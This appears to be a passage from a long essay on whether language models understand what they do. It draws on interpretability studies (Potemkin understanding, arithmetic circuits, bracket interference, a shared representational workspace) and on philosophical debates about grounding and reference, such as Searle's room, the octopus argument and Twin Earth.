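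A defender of the echo view could reply that a system may generate many attempts and keep the one that passes a check. Blind search would be hopeless, because a proof that required 1,000 choices between two plausible steps would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible versions. The system must therefore favour promising steps. But a checker lets a moderately reliable system succeed much more often. If each of 500 steps had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a complete attempt would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas a system that could check and retry each step would nearly always finish.

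A proof therefore doesn't show how the model chose its steps. The model might represent the mathematical objects and work out what follows from them, or it might combine thousands of heuristics about which technique tends to help with each kind of problem, much as Llama3-8B combines heuristics to work out a sum. It probably does some of both. As with the programs that solve ARC puzzles, the success is also due to the whole system, not just the model.

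These proofs refute the simplest form of the echo view, which holds that a model can only return what its training text already contains. They also make the more careful form, which holds that models combine surface patterns without any structure that matches the subject, much less plausible, because those patterns would have to keep a long argument valid on material that no text had covered. To refute the careful form directly, researchers would have to find the relevant structure in the model and change it, which outside researchers cannot do with a model that Anthropic has not released.

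## Checking whether the model's abilities hold together

Exams work for people because some abilities tend to occur together. A student who can explain what a haiku is can usually also write one and notice a faulty one, so a teacher who hears a good explanation seldom checks the rest. Many people make the same inference when a language model explains something well. That inference is safe only if the model's abilities also occur together, and several experiments suggest that they often don't.

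### Explaining a rule and following it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that short exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct one. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any interpretation f that people hold,

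if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose a haiku is any poem whose three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose also that people who get this wrong either expect 8 syllables in the middle line or accept any three-line poem. One poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. But a model might have an interpretation that no person holds, for example that a haiku must also mention nature. It would reject the same poem and pass the test, but later wrongly reject a proper haiku about a bus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great.

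The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, asking it to judge whether an example was an instance of the concept, produce an instance under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum for psychological biases.

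The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after a correct definition. For judging examples, guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. (The paper doubles its figures for that task, so that guessing scores 1.)

| Model | Judging examples | Producing an instance | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
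| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they do not. If a person had made this mistake because they misunderstood the scheme or thought the words rhymed, they would also have got the explanation or the last question wrong.

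Such failures could come from one wrong but consistent interpretation or from several conflicting ones. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by having nine models generate an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify it. The two answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and about 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which misclassified almost a quarter of the researchers' examples but rarely gave conflicting answers.

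In another test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, gave both correct and slightly incorrect answers, and graded them. About 31 per cent of the time, the grade did not match whether the answer was meant to be correct. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

The study is good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misuse it. It is weaker evidence that their failures are unlike human ones, because the researchers did not give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. They judged from examples that such people would not make these mistakes. That judgment is hard to dispute for "out" and "soft", but people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a stranger's Reddit post commits it. All seven models date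 from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Explaining a method the model did not use

Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Queloz and Beckmann recount that when the model adds 36 and 59, one route through the network uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate a result of about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they select 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

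The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. Its training text describes carrying many times and presumably never describes the pair of routes it used, so training could easily have taught it to add one way and explain addition another way. The model really can do both. But carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who inferred from the explanation that the model could add very long numbers would be relying on a procedure it had not used.

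### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann expect such mismatches because they think many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They call this *polyphony*. They compare a model to a jury with a new panel of jurors every morning. Each panel reads the notes on a shared table, which stands for the residual stream, and adds its own. Some notes are expert and others are careless. The last panel has to turn them all into one verdict, and it can do so without any juror having understood the whole case.

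There is evidence that several circuits can each be enough for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could sustain its performance when all the others were masked, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches found multiple circuits with little overlap. This does not show that the intact model uses all these circuits, because a search with so many connections to choose from might find a set that works only when everything else is masked. That concern applies less to experiments on GPT-2 Small. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and if researchers suppress one of the attention heads that copy the name, heads in later layers compensate.

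Mechanisms can also work against one another. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium completes arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Early layers favour B because they repeat the first premise. A head in a middle layer then responds to the repeated B by lowering its score, and later heads carry the result to the final position, where C scores higher than B. The model still needed this circuit when the researchers replaced the letters with words, but heads that encode knowledge of the world then also influenced the answer.

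Queloz and Beckmann interpret this as a sound circuit that an argument's content can override. They report that the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. Kim and colleagues are more cautious about the circuit, concluding that it transfers between forms of argument but does not involve general, abstract logical primitives. Lowering the score of a repeated term happens to work for valid arguments of this form. But "All A are B. All C are B" also repeats B, and it does not follow that all A are C. Testing the circuit on such invalid arguments would help show whether it is sound.

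The written reasoning of larger models sometimes shows a similar preference for plausible content. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports a test with nested clauses in which Gemini matched a bicycle with "cycled around" because that made sense, although the sentence structure required "orbited". Claude worked through the structure of another implausible sentence and answered correctly. A model can describe its own method incorrectly, so its written reasoning is weaker evidence about mechanisms than the experiments on GPT-2.

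The bracket errors mentioned earlier are the clearest case of interference. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion weights on lines of code such as "print(str(str(523", which needs three closing brackets. Every model was always right when the line needed one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head out of 1,024 favoured the right number almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 per cent accuracy.

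A model can do worse than one of its parts. For example, suppose a reliable head adds 3 points to the right answer, while four unreliable components each add 1 point to the right answer and 2 to a wrong one. The wrong answer wins by 8 to 7. If the head's contribution doubles, the right answer wins by 10 to 8. Rai and colleagues ranked each model's components by their reliability on training examples and multiplied the contributions of the best ones by up to 2. This removed almost all the errors in some models without harming their general coding ability. The same method improved arithmetic by up to about 20 per cent.

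To make the repair, the researchers had to use correct answers to rank the components. So the models contained the components needed for a solution but did not give them enough weight. Many of these components were also narrow. Rai and colleagues count a component as sound if it is at least 70 per cent accurate on two or more of the four kinds of line, and in the smallest GPT-2 only one head and no neurons met even that standard.

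### Sound circuitry in control

If many mechanisms contribute to each output, two natural inferences become unsafe. Queloz and Beckmann call the first the *localisation fallacy*. A researcher finds that a model solves some problems with a sound circuit, sees that this circuit is idle on other problems, and concludes that the model does not understand those. But another sound circuit may be solving them. The second, the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, is the mistake described earlier of treating a crude heuristic as a sign that the model has no sound procedure. Each of the two routes to 95 is crude, but together they give the right sum. An idle circuit or a crude heuristic is still some evidence, and it gives good reason for doubt if a researcher has looked hard for other mechanisms and found none.

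By their own definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from *sound circuitry* for the task. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states match the parts and dependencies of the subject that matter for the task, the match is not accidental, and the circuitry would produce correct answers if it controlled the output. The model must contain this circuitry, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and it must control the output. The taxi model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, so it did not always apply the map correctly. The bracket models failed because their sound circuitry did not control the output.

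Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding (how accurate and general the circuitry is) from its *hold* (how reliably the circuitry governs the output). Deep understanding with a weak hold and shallow understanding with a firm hold can both produce patchy results, so we may not be able to tell which a model has from its behaviour alone.

By this definition, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", because no sound circuitry for rhyming controlled the output. This would be true even if the model contained a sound circuit that other mechanisms overrode. The definition allows more room for understanding in general, because it is applied to each ability separately. GPT-4o could count as understanding ABAB rhymes for explaining them but not for writing them. The combined standard suggested earlier also requires the ability to use a representation,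 so by that standard GPT-4o would have at best a partial understanding of the rhyme scheme.

A more serious danger is that researchers will find "sound" circuitry by luck, because a large model has so many components that some will match the right answers by chance. The lines in the bracket experiment differed only in the number they printed and in how many brackets they needed, so there were effectively only four cases. Suppose each head favoured an arbitrary number of brackets in each case. The chance of being right in all four would be 1/4⁴, or 1 in 256, so about four of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads would pass by luck. Only one head passed. It attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open, which is relevant to the task and is better evidence that it did not pass by luck.

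GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot look inside the model for such evidence. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme may be polyphonic rather than an illusion, but they acknowledge that one cannot tell from its behaviour whether sound circuitry was missing, idle, misapplied or overruled. Their interpretation is therefore as unproven as the potemkin one. It seems reasonable to credit a model with overruled understanding only when someone has found the circuit and shown that strengthening it corrects the model's answers in new kinds of case, not just those used to select the circuit.

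### Fractured or shared representations

If different abilities use different mechanisms, they might also use separate representations of the same thing. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that conventional training tends to produce such fractured representations. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved on a website where people repeatedly selected images they liked, and others were conventionally trained to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but changing one weight in an evolved network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as a skull's mouth, while similar changes in the conventionally trained networks tended to distort the picture. Drawing a single picture requires little reuse of a network's parts, so this is weak evidence about language models. Freeborn also describes the understanding of deep learning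 systems as fractured, but Queloz and Beckmann reject the word because it implies that the understanding was once unified, and parallel mechanisms can make a model more robust.

The strongest evidence against a complete fracture comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to output a particular word at some point, not necessarily next. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

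J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

which measures how a small change to the activation vector h at position t affects the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts to capture a general tendency instead of an effect in one context, and used the result to find one direction for each token. Activations that combine a small number of these directions make up what they call the *J-space*. They compare it to a *global workspace*, which in one neuroscientific theory is a small store that many specialised brain processes can read.

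If many mechanisms use the same representation, one change to it should alter many answers consistently. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested this by replacing the direction for France with the one for China, in the same way for every prompt. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. In this example, the model passed the test proposed earlier for Texas and California. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer became the top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the change was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which the model may represent in some other way.

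Gurnee and colleagues also gave the same model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model then identified the language as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the model's writing relied on information separate from the representation it used to report the language, and an intervention could make the two inconsistent.

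When the researchers removed the most active J-space directions across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements were hardly affected. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to share representations when it reports or combines information, while much of its routine processing runs separately. The swaps also suggest that its representations are neither completely fractured nor completely unified. The swap from France to China changed more than one answer, but the swap from Spanish to French did not change the language of the continuation.

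These experiments changed the J-space instead of only describing it, which matters because a model can have a workspace without using it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports on models built with specialised modules, a limited workspace and a broadcast to all the modules. In two of them, setting the broadcast to zero changed no output, because a single module could read everything it needed. Other models in the study depended on their workspace.

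The J-space method finds only concepts that have a single-token name, and it shows which concepts are active but not how the model binds them together. It selects directions for their effect on words, so their influence on the model's reports is less surprising than their influence on its silent reasoning. Anthropic did the research on its own models, although outside neuroscientists have examined it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the research developed partly in response to their questions.

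### How different people are

People, too, can have one ability while lacking a related one. Patients with blindsight, who have lost part of their vision through brain damage, can guess an object's location more accurately than chance while reporting that they see nothing. Native speakers follow grammar rules they cannot state. Queloz and Beckmann add that different groups of neurons can perform the same function, and that people who are sure they understand a familiar mechanism often discover gaps when they try to explain it.

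People with blindsight and speakers who follow grammar rules can do something they can't describe. GPT-4o, by contrast, described the rhyme scheme but failed to follow it. People can also describe a tennis serve without being able to hit one, but that is because hitting one takes physical skill. Anyone who can judge whether two words rhyme can complete the poem by trying words until one fits. The main difference between people and GPT-4o may therefore be that people check their work. Queloz and Beckmann similarly think that people make their understanding coherent by testing and revising it, often with pen and paper.

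Models can do some of this by writing out intermediate steps. Queloz and Beckmann cite 2026 research by Venhoff and colleagues, which found that a reasoning model's planning, checking and backtracking already had counterparts in the earlier model it was trained from. Using a simple classifier to select which of these moves the earlier model should make next closed most of the performance gap between the two. In the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, the two models that contradicted themselves least about their own examples, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models. But when they graded answers to questions they had written themselves, their grades still failed to match in about 33 and 25 per cent of cases, respectively.

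## Deciding whether representations learned from text are about the world

A feature could pass every test described so far and still stand only for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and the words that usually accompany them. This is possible even if the feature responds to the bridge under many descriptions and altering it changes what the model concludes about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that model accepts pictures as well as text, so the harder case is a similar feature in a model that has received only text. Beckmann and Queloz explain why a close correlation between the feature and the bridge would not persuade a sceptic. Any model that predicts the output of a complicated process has to compress it, and efficient compression produces internal variables that correlate with variables in the process.

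A *theory of content* explains what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another. Three well-known thought experiments suggest that, under any such theory, the internal states of a text-trained model could not stand for things in the world.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it specifies and passes back answers that make sense to Chinese speakers, without understanding a word. Searle's premises are that a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, and that doing so is not enough for meaning. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The argument also applies to neural networks, since the person could do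 a network's multiplications by hand.

The best reply to Searle is that any understanding would belong to the whole system, of which the person is only one part. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand. But someone who worked through a language model's arithmetic in their head might calculate the strength of the bridge feature many times without noticing that it tracked anything, so their ignorance is weak evidence about what the numbers represent. The reply shows that Searle's conclusion does not follow, but it does not show that the room understands, because it leaves unexplained where meaning would come from.

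Stevan Harnad's *symbol grounding problem*, from 1990, is narrower. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Harnad asked how a system's symbols could be meaningful in themselves, whether or not the system understands anything, and that his target was programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Looking up a string of symbols leads only to more strings, so nothing connects a string to the thing it refers to. Any meaning has to come from a reader who already knows the language. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, perhaps with the help of neural networks.

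One can reply that a language model's vectors, unlike the symbols in the dictionary, are not arbitrary. The written word "horse" could have had any shape, but the position of its vector reflects how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this difference but think that a similar problem remains, because the vectors might reflect only patterns in language. They also reject Harnad's solution, because linking a word's vector to an image's vector connects two representations without explaining what makes the image's vector about a horse. They think the link that matters is between a representation and the thing itself, which they call *referential grounding*. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

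Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the octopus argument in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can manage small talk, but when A reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that the octopus cannot learn this relation because it observes only the expressions.

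The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a learner with only text will fail when a new situation requires knowledge of the world. The prediction has not held up well for language models, which learn from vastly more text than two islanders could exchange, including much about bears. But the claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, since it would apply equally to an octopus that gave excellent advice.

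The best reply to that claim is that the form of language depends partly on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "veni, vidi, vici", and to mention near things before distant ones, as in "here and there". The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues found in word counts is a larger pattern of the same sort. So a text-trained model receives information about the world. But, as Yetman's map of Toronto showed, carrying information about something is not enough to represent it.

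### Meaning from conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the meaning of a system's internal state comes largely from its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to the system's other states. On their view, researchers cannot tell whether a model has meanings from its training data or objective, so they have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. If a model's feature for a particular bridge were linked to its representations of San Francisco, crossing water and suspension cables, that feature would have at least part of the meaning that the bridge's name has for people.

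This theory works best for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. For names of things, it faces an objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, retold in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023). Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences about "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

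Twin Earth could also have a copy of the bridge and of everything written about it. Models trained on the two planets could then be identical, so conceptual role could not determine which bridge either model's feature was about. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning, and reference may be a separate aspect.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

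Mandelkern and Linzen draw a different lesson from such cases. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same words. Luke read this claim in one short article and knows nothing else about Peano. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, rather than something true about Gödel, who actually proved the theorem.

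Luke therefore refers to Peano without having met him, recognising him or believing anything substantial and true about him. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he needs to belong to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. A model's training text consists of words with this kind of history, so the model's isolation from the world need not prevent its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a language community, so they do not claim to have shown that its words refer.

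Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a speaker inherits a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others did. They draw on Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach. Kripke noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, because the speaker lacks that intention. Intentions also settle ambiguities. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

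For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that the thought behind Sita's sentence contains the concept of the animal, and she need not reflect on any of this. They deny that a model has anything comparable, partly because "bat" receives the same vector whichever thing it refers to. But, as with "bank", only the starting vector is the same, so a model may well produce the word from a different state for each kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of vectors can be interpreted in endless ways. This is a fair challenge, but theories of content try to meet it, so raising it does not show that they all fail.

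A more serious limitation is that inherited reference concerns words and explains little about features. A simple n-gram model also produces the name "Peano" from texts in which people used it to refer to Peano. If that history were sufficient, a system that only reproduces patterns of words could refer as well as one with a detailed model of the subject. Requiring community membership might exclude the n-gram model, but explaining why would require a fuller account of membership.

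### Functions fixed by training

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a theory from the philosophy of biology to features. On this theory, the function of a heart is to pump blood because animals have hearts today as a result of past hearts keeping animals alive by pumping blood. Similarly, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning preserved the state because the information was useful. The theory explains how a state can be wrong. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge.

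A text-trained model's link to the world is indirect, but so are many human links. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. It is harder to show that training selected a state for its connection to the world, since next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning. Suppose judges always choose the more accurate of two answers, and training then makes such answers more probable. States that help produce true answers would then persist because of how the world is.

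The judges are a weak point in this argument. Training selects for agreement with them, which coincides with truth only where they know or check the facts. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". A defender can reply that natural selection also works through imperfect proxies. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of frogs, which snap at any small black flying thing. Evolution preserved the habit because many of those things were nutritious flies, so catching something else counts as a failure. One could similarly argue that fine-tuning works because the judges are mostly right.

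In a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough for a model's representations to be about the world. Training preserved Othello-GPT's board representation because it tracked the positions that determined the next legal moves. It is less clear that this extends to ordinary text, where a model can often predict the next word using only word patterns.

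Even simple devices can meet the theory's conditions for having content. A reader who commented on the summary pointed out that engineers also tune the states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that these states have simple contents, because they do not claim that having content amounts to having a mind or understanding language.

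### Structure that the system exploits

A map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map match those between places. The probes on Llama-2 and the taxi model found matches of this kind, but a match by itself means very little. Suppose a network has three states with strengths 7, 2 and 5, and someone pairs them, in that order, with San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco, which run from south to north. Greater strength does not correspond to being further north. One can create a match by pairing the cities with 2, 5 and 7 instead, or by keeping the original pairing and defining a new relation, "outranks", in which the second state outranks the first and the third outranks both. "Outranks" then matches "is further north than" perfectly, and a relation could be defined in the same way for any three objects.

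Any collection with enough members can be given any structure in this way, a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Fixing the pairing and the relation in advance helps. If the strengths are in random order, the chance that they match the order of three cities is 1 in 6, and for ten cities 1 in 3,628,800. But even an order that matches too well to be chance can match several things. An order that fits the latitudes of cities may also fit the statistics of their names, as the probes on static word vectors showed.

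Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the match. For that, later processing must respond to the internal relation. Slight colour differences between the neurons in someone's brain might happen to mirror relations between objects around that person, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. The system's success must also depend on how good the match is. A frog's brain might respond to distances between its own states, and those distances might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

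There is some evidence that language models respond to relations between their states. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. When they added the same vector in questions about other countries, it tended to make the right capital more likely, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

It is harder to establish whether a model's success depends on a match with the world, because the answer depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which description applies. A model trained only on prediction succeeds by producing probable text, while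 fine-tuning for accuracy makes truth part of the task.

A model that only predicts text could still use facts to work out which text is probable. For instance, it might imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the true capital and then changing it. Williams proposes an experiment that relies on differences between geography and word statistics. Canberra is Australia's capital, for example, but texts may well mention Australia more often with Sydney. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the geography or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

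The closest experiment, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, covered only the geographical side. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they shifted a city's activations away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Williams objects that Chen's team scored the answers by whether they were true, although neither model had been fine-tuned to give true answers, and did not test the rival structure. The static word vectors that Barenholtz used as a control could provide that structure.

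### Sensory knowledge and convergence

If models trained only on text learned only about words, they should represent sensory matters especially poorly. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared how three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, represent colour terms with a standard three-dimensional scheme of how people perceive colours. Terms for similar colours, such as "violet" and "purple", tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. However, people also write about similar colours in similar ways, so the match does not show that the models use the structure of colours rather than that of colour words.

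In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by OpenAI and Google models. The models agreed with people most on properties unrelated to the senses, such as emotional tone, less on sensory properties, and least on how much a thing involves movements of the body. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual properties, though they differed from the other models in other ways too. The ratings are outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' representations, but they suggest that text leaves gaps in what a model learns about how things look and feel.

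Such gaps need not prevent reference. Someone blind from birth can talk about the Golden Gate Bridge and know that it is orange. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if a separate program controls the robot's movements. They see a stronger case for grounding in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, positions of the robot's body and actions. Such training keeps some internal states because they help to change the world in the intended way.

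Comparisons between models trained on different kinds of data provide further evidence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the *platonic representation hypothesis*. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether items that were close neighbours in one model's representations were also close neighbours in the other's. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. This is hard to explain if language models represent only facts about words, because some of the vision models had learned from images alone. But the overlap was low, reaching about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours.

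Fabian Gröger and colleagues criticised the evidence in 2026, showing that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although language and vision models still agreed on which items were close neighbours. This remaining agreement supports the view that text preserves some of the world's structure. It does not show that either model exploits that structure, so by Williams's standard it cannot settle what their states represent.

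### Verdicts on the bridge feature

The theories give different verdicts on a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a model that has learned only from text.

| Theory | Verdict on the feature | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | It has the part of the meaning that its links to other states supply | Changing it leaves related conclusions as they were |
| Inherited reference | The words it helps to produce refer to the bridge if the model belongs to the language community; the feature itself gets no verdict | Reasons to deny the model membership |
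| Selected function | It is about the bridge if training preserved it for making answers accurate; after prediction alone, this is less certain | It helped only with wording during training |
| Exploited structure | It is about the bridge if its relations to features for other things match the world and success depends on that match | Matching word statistics improves performance more |

Experiments can settle some of this by showing which conclusions depend on the feature and, with Williams's comparison, which structure the model exploits. Researchers could also use copies of the model saved during training to examine what the feature contributed at each stage.

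No experiment on the model could settle the dispute with Searle, because he would expect a program without understanding to produce the same results. Experiments also couldn't settle whether history matters, as in the earlier case of the AI therapist that had met Alex but not Alex B. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, only the trained model would have a feature about the bridge according to the selection theory, but the features in both models would have the same meaning according to conceptual role theory. Experiments on the models from Earth and Twin Earth couldn't settle which bridge a feature refers to either.

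The choice of task is also partly a philosophical decision. For Williams, whether "Warsaw" is a mistake after Poland's capital has moved to Kraków depends on the model's past training. A traveller who uses a purely predictive model as a guide would call that answer a mistake regardless of how the model was trained. An experiment can measure how well the model does by either standard, but it cannot show which standard determines what the model's states are about.
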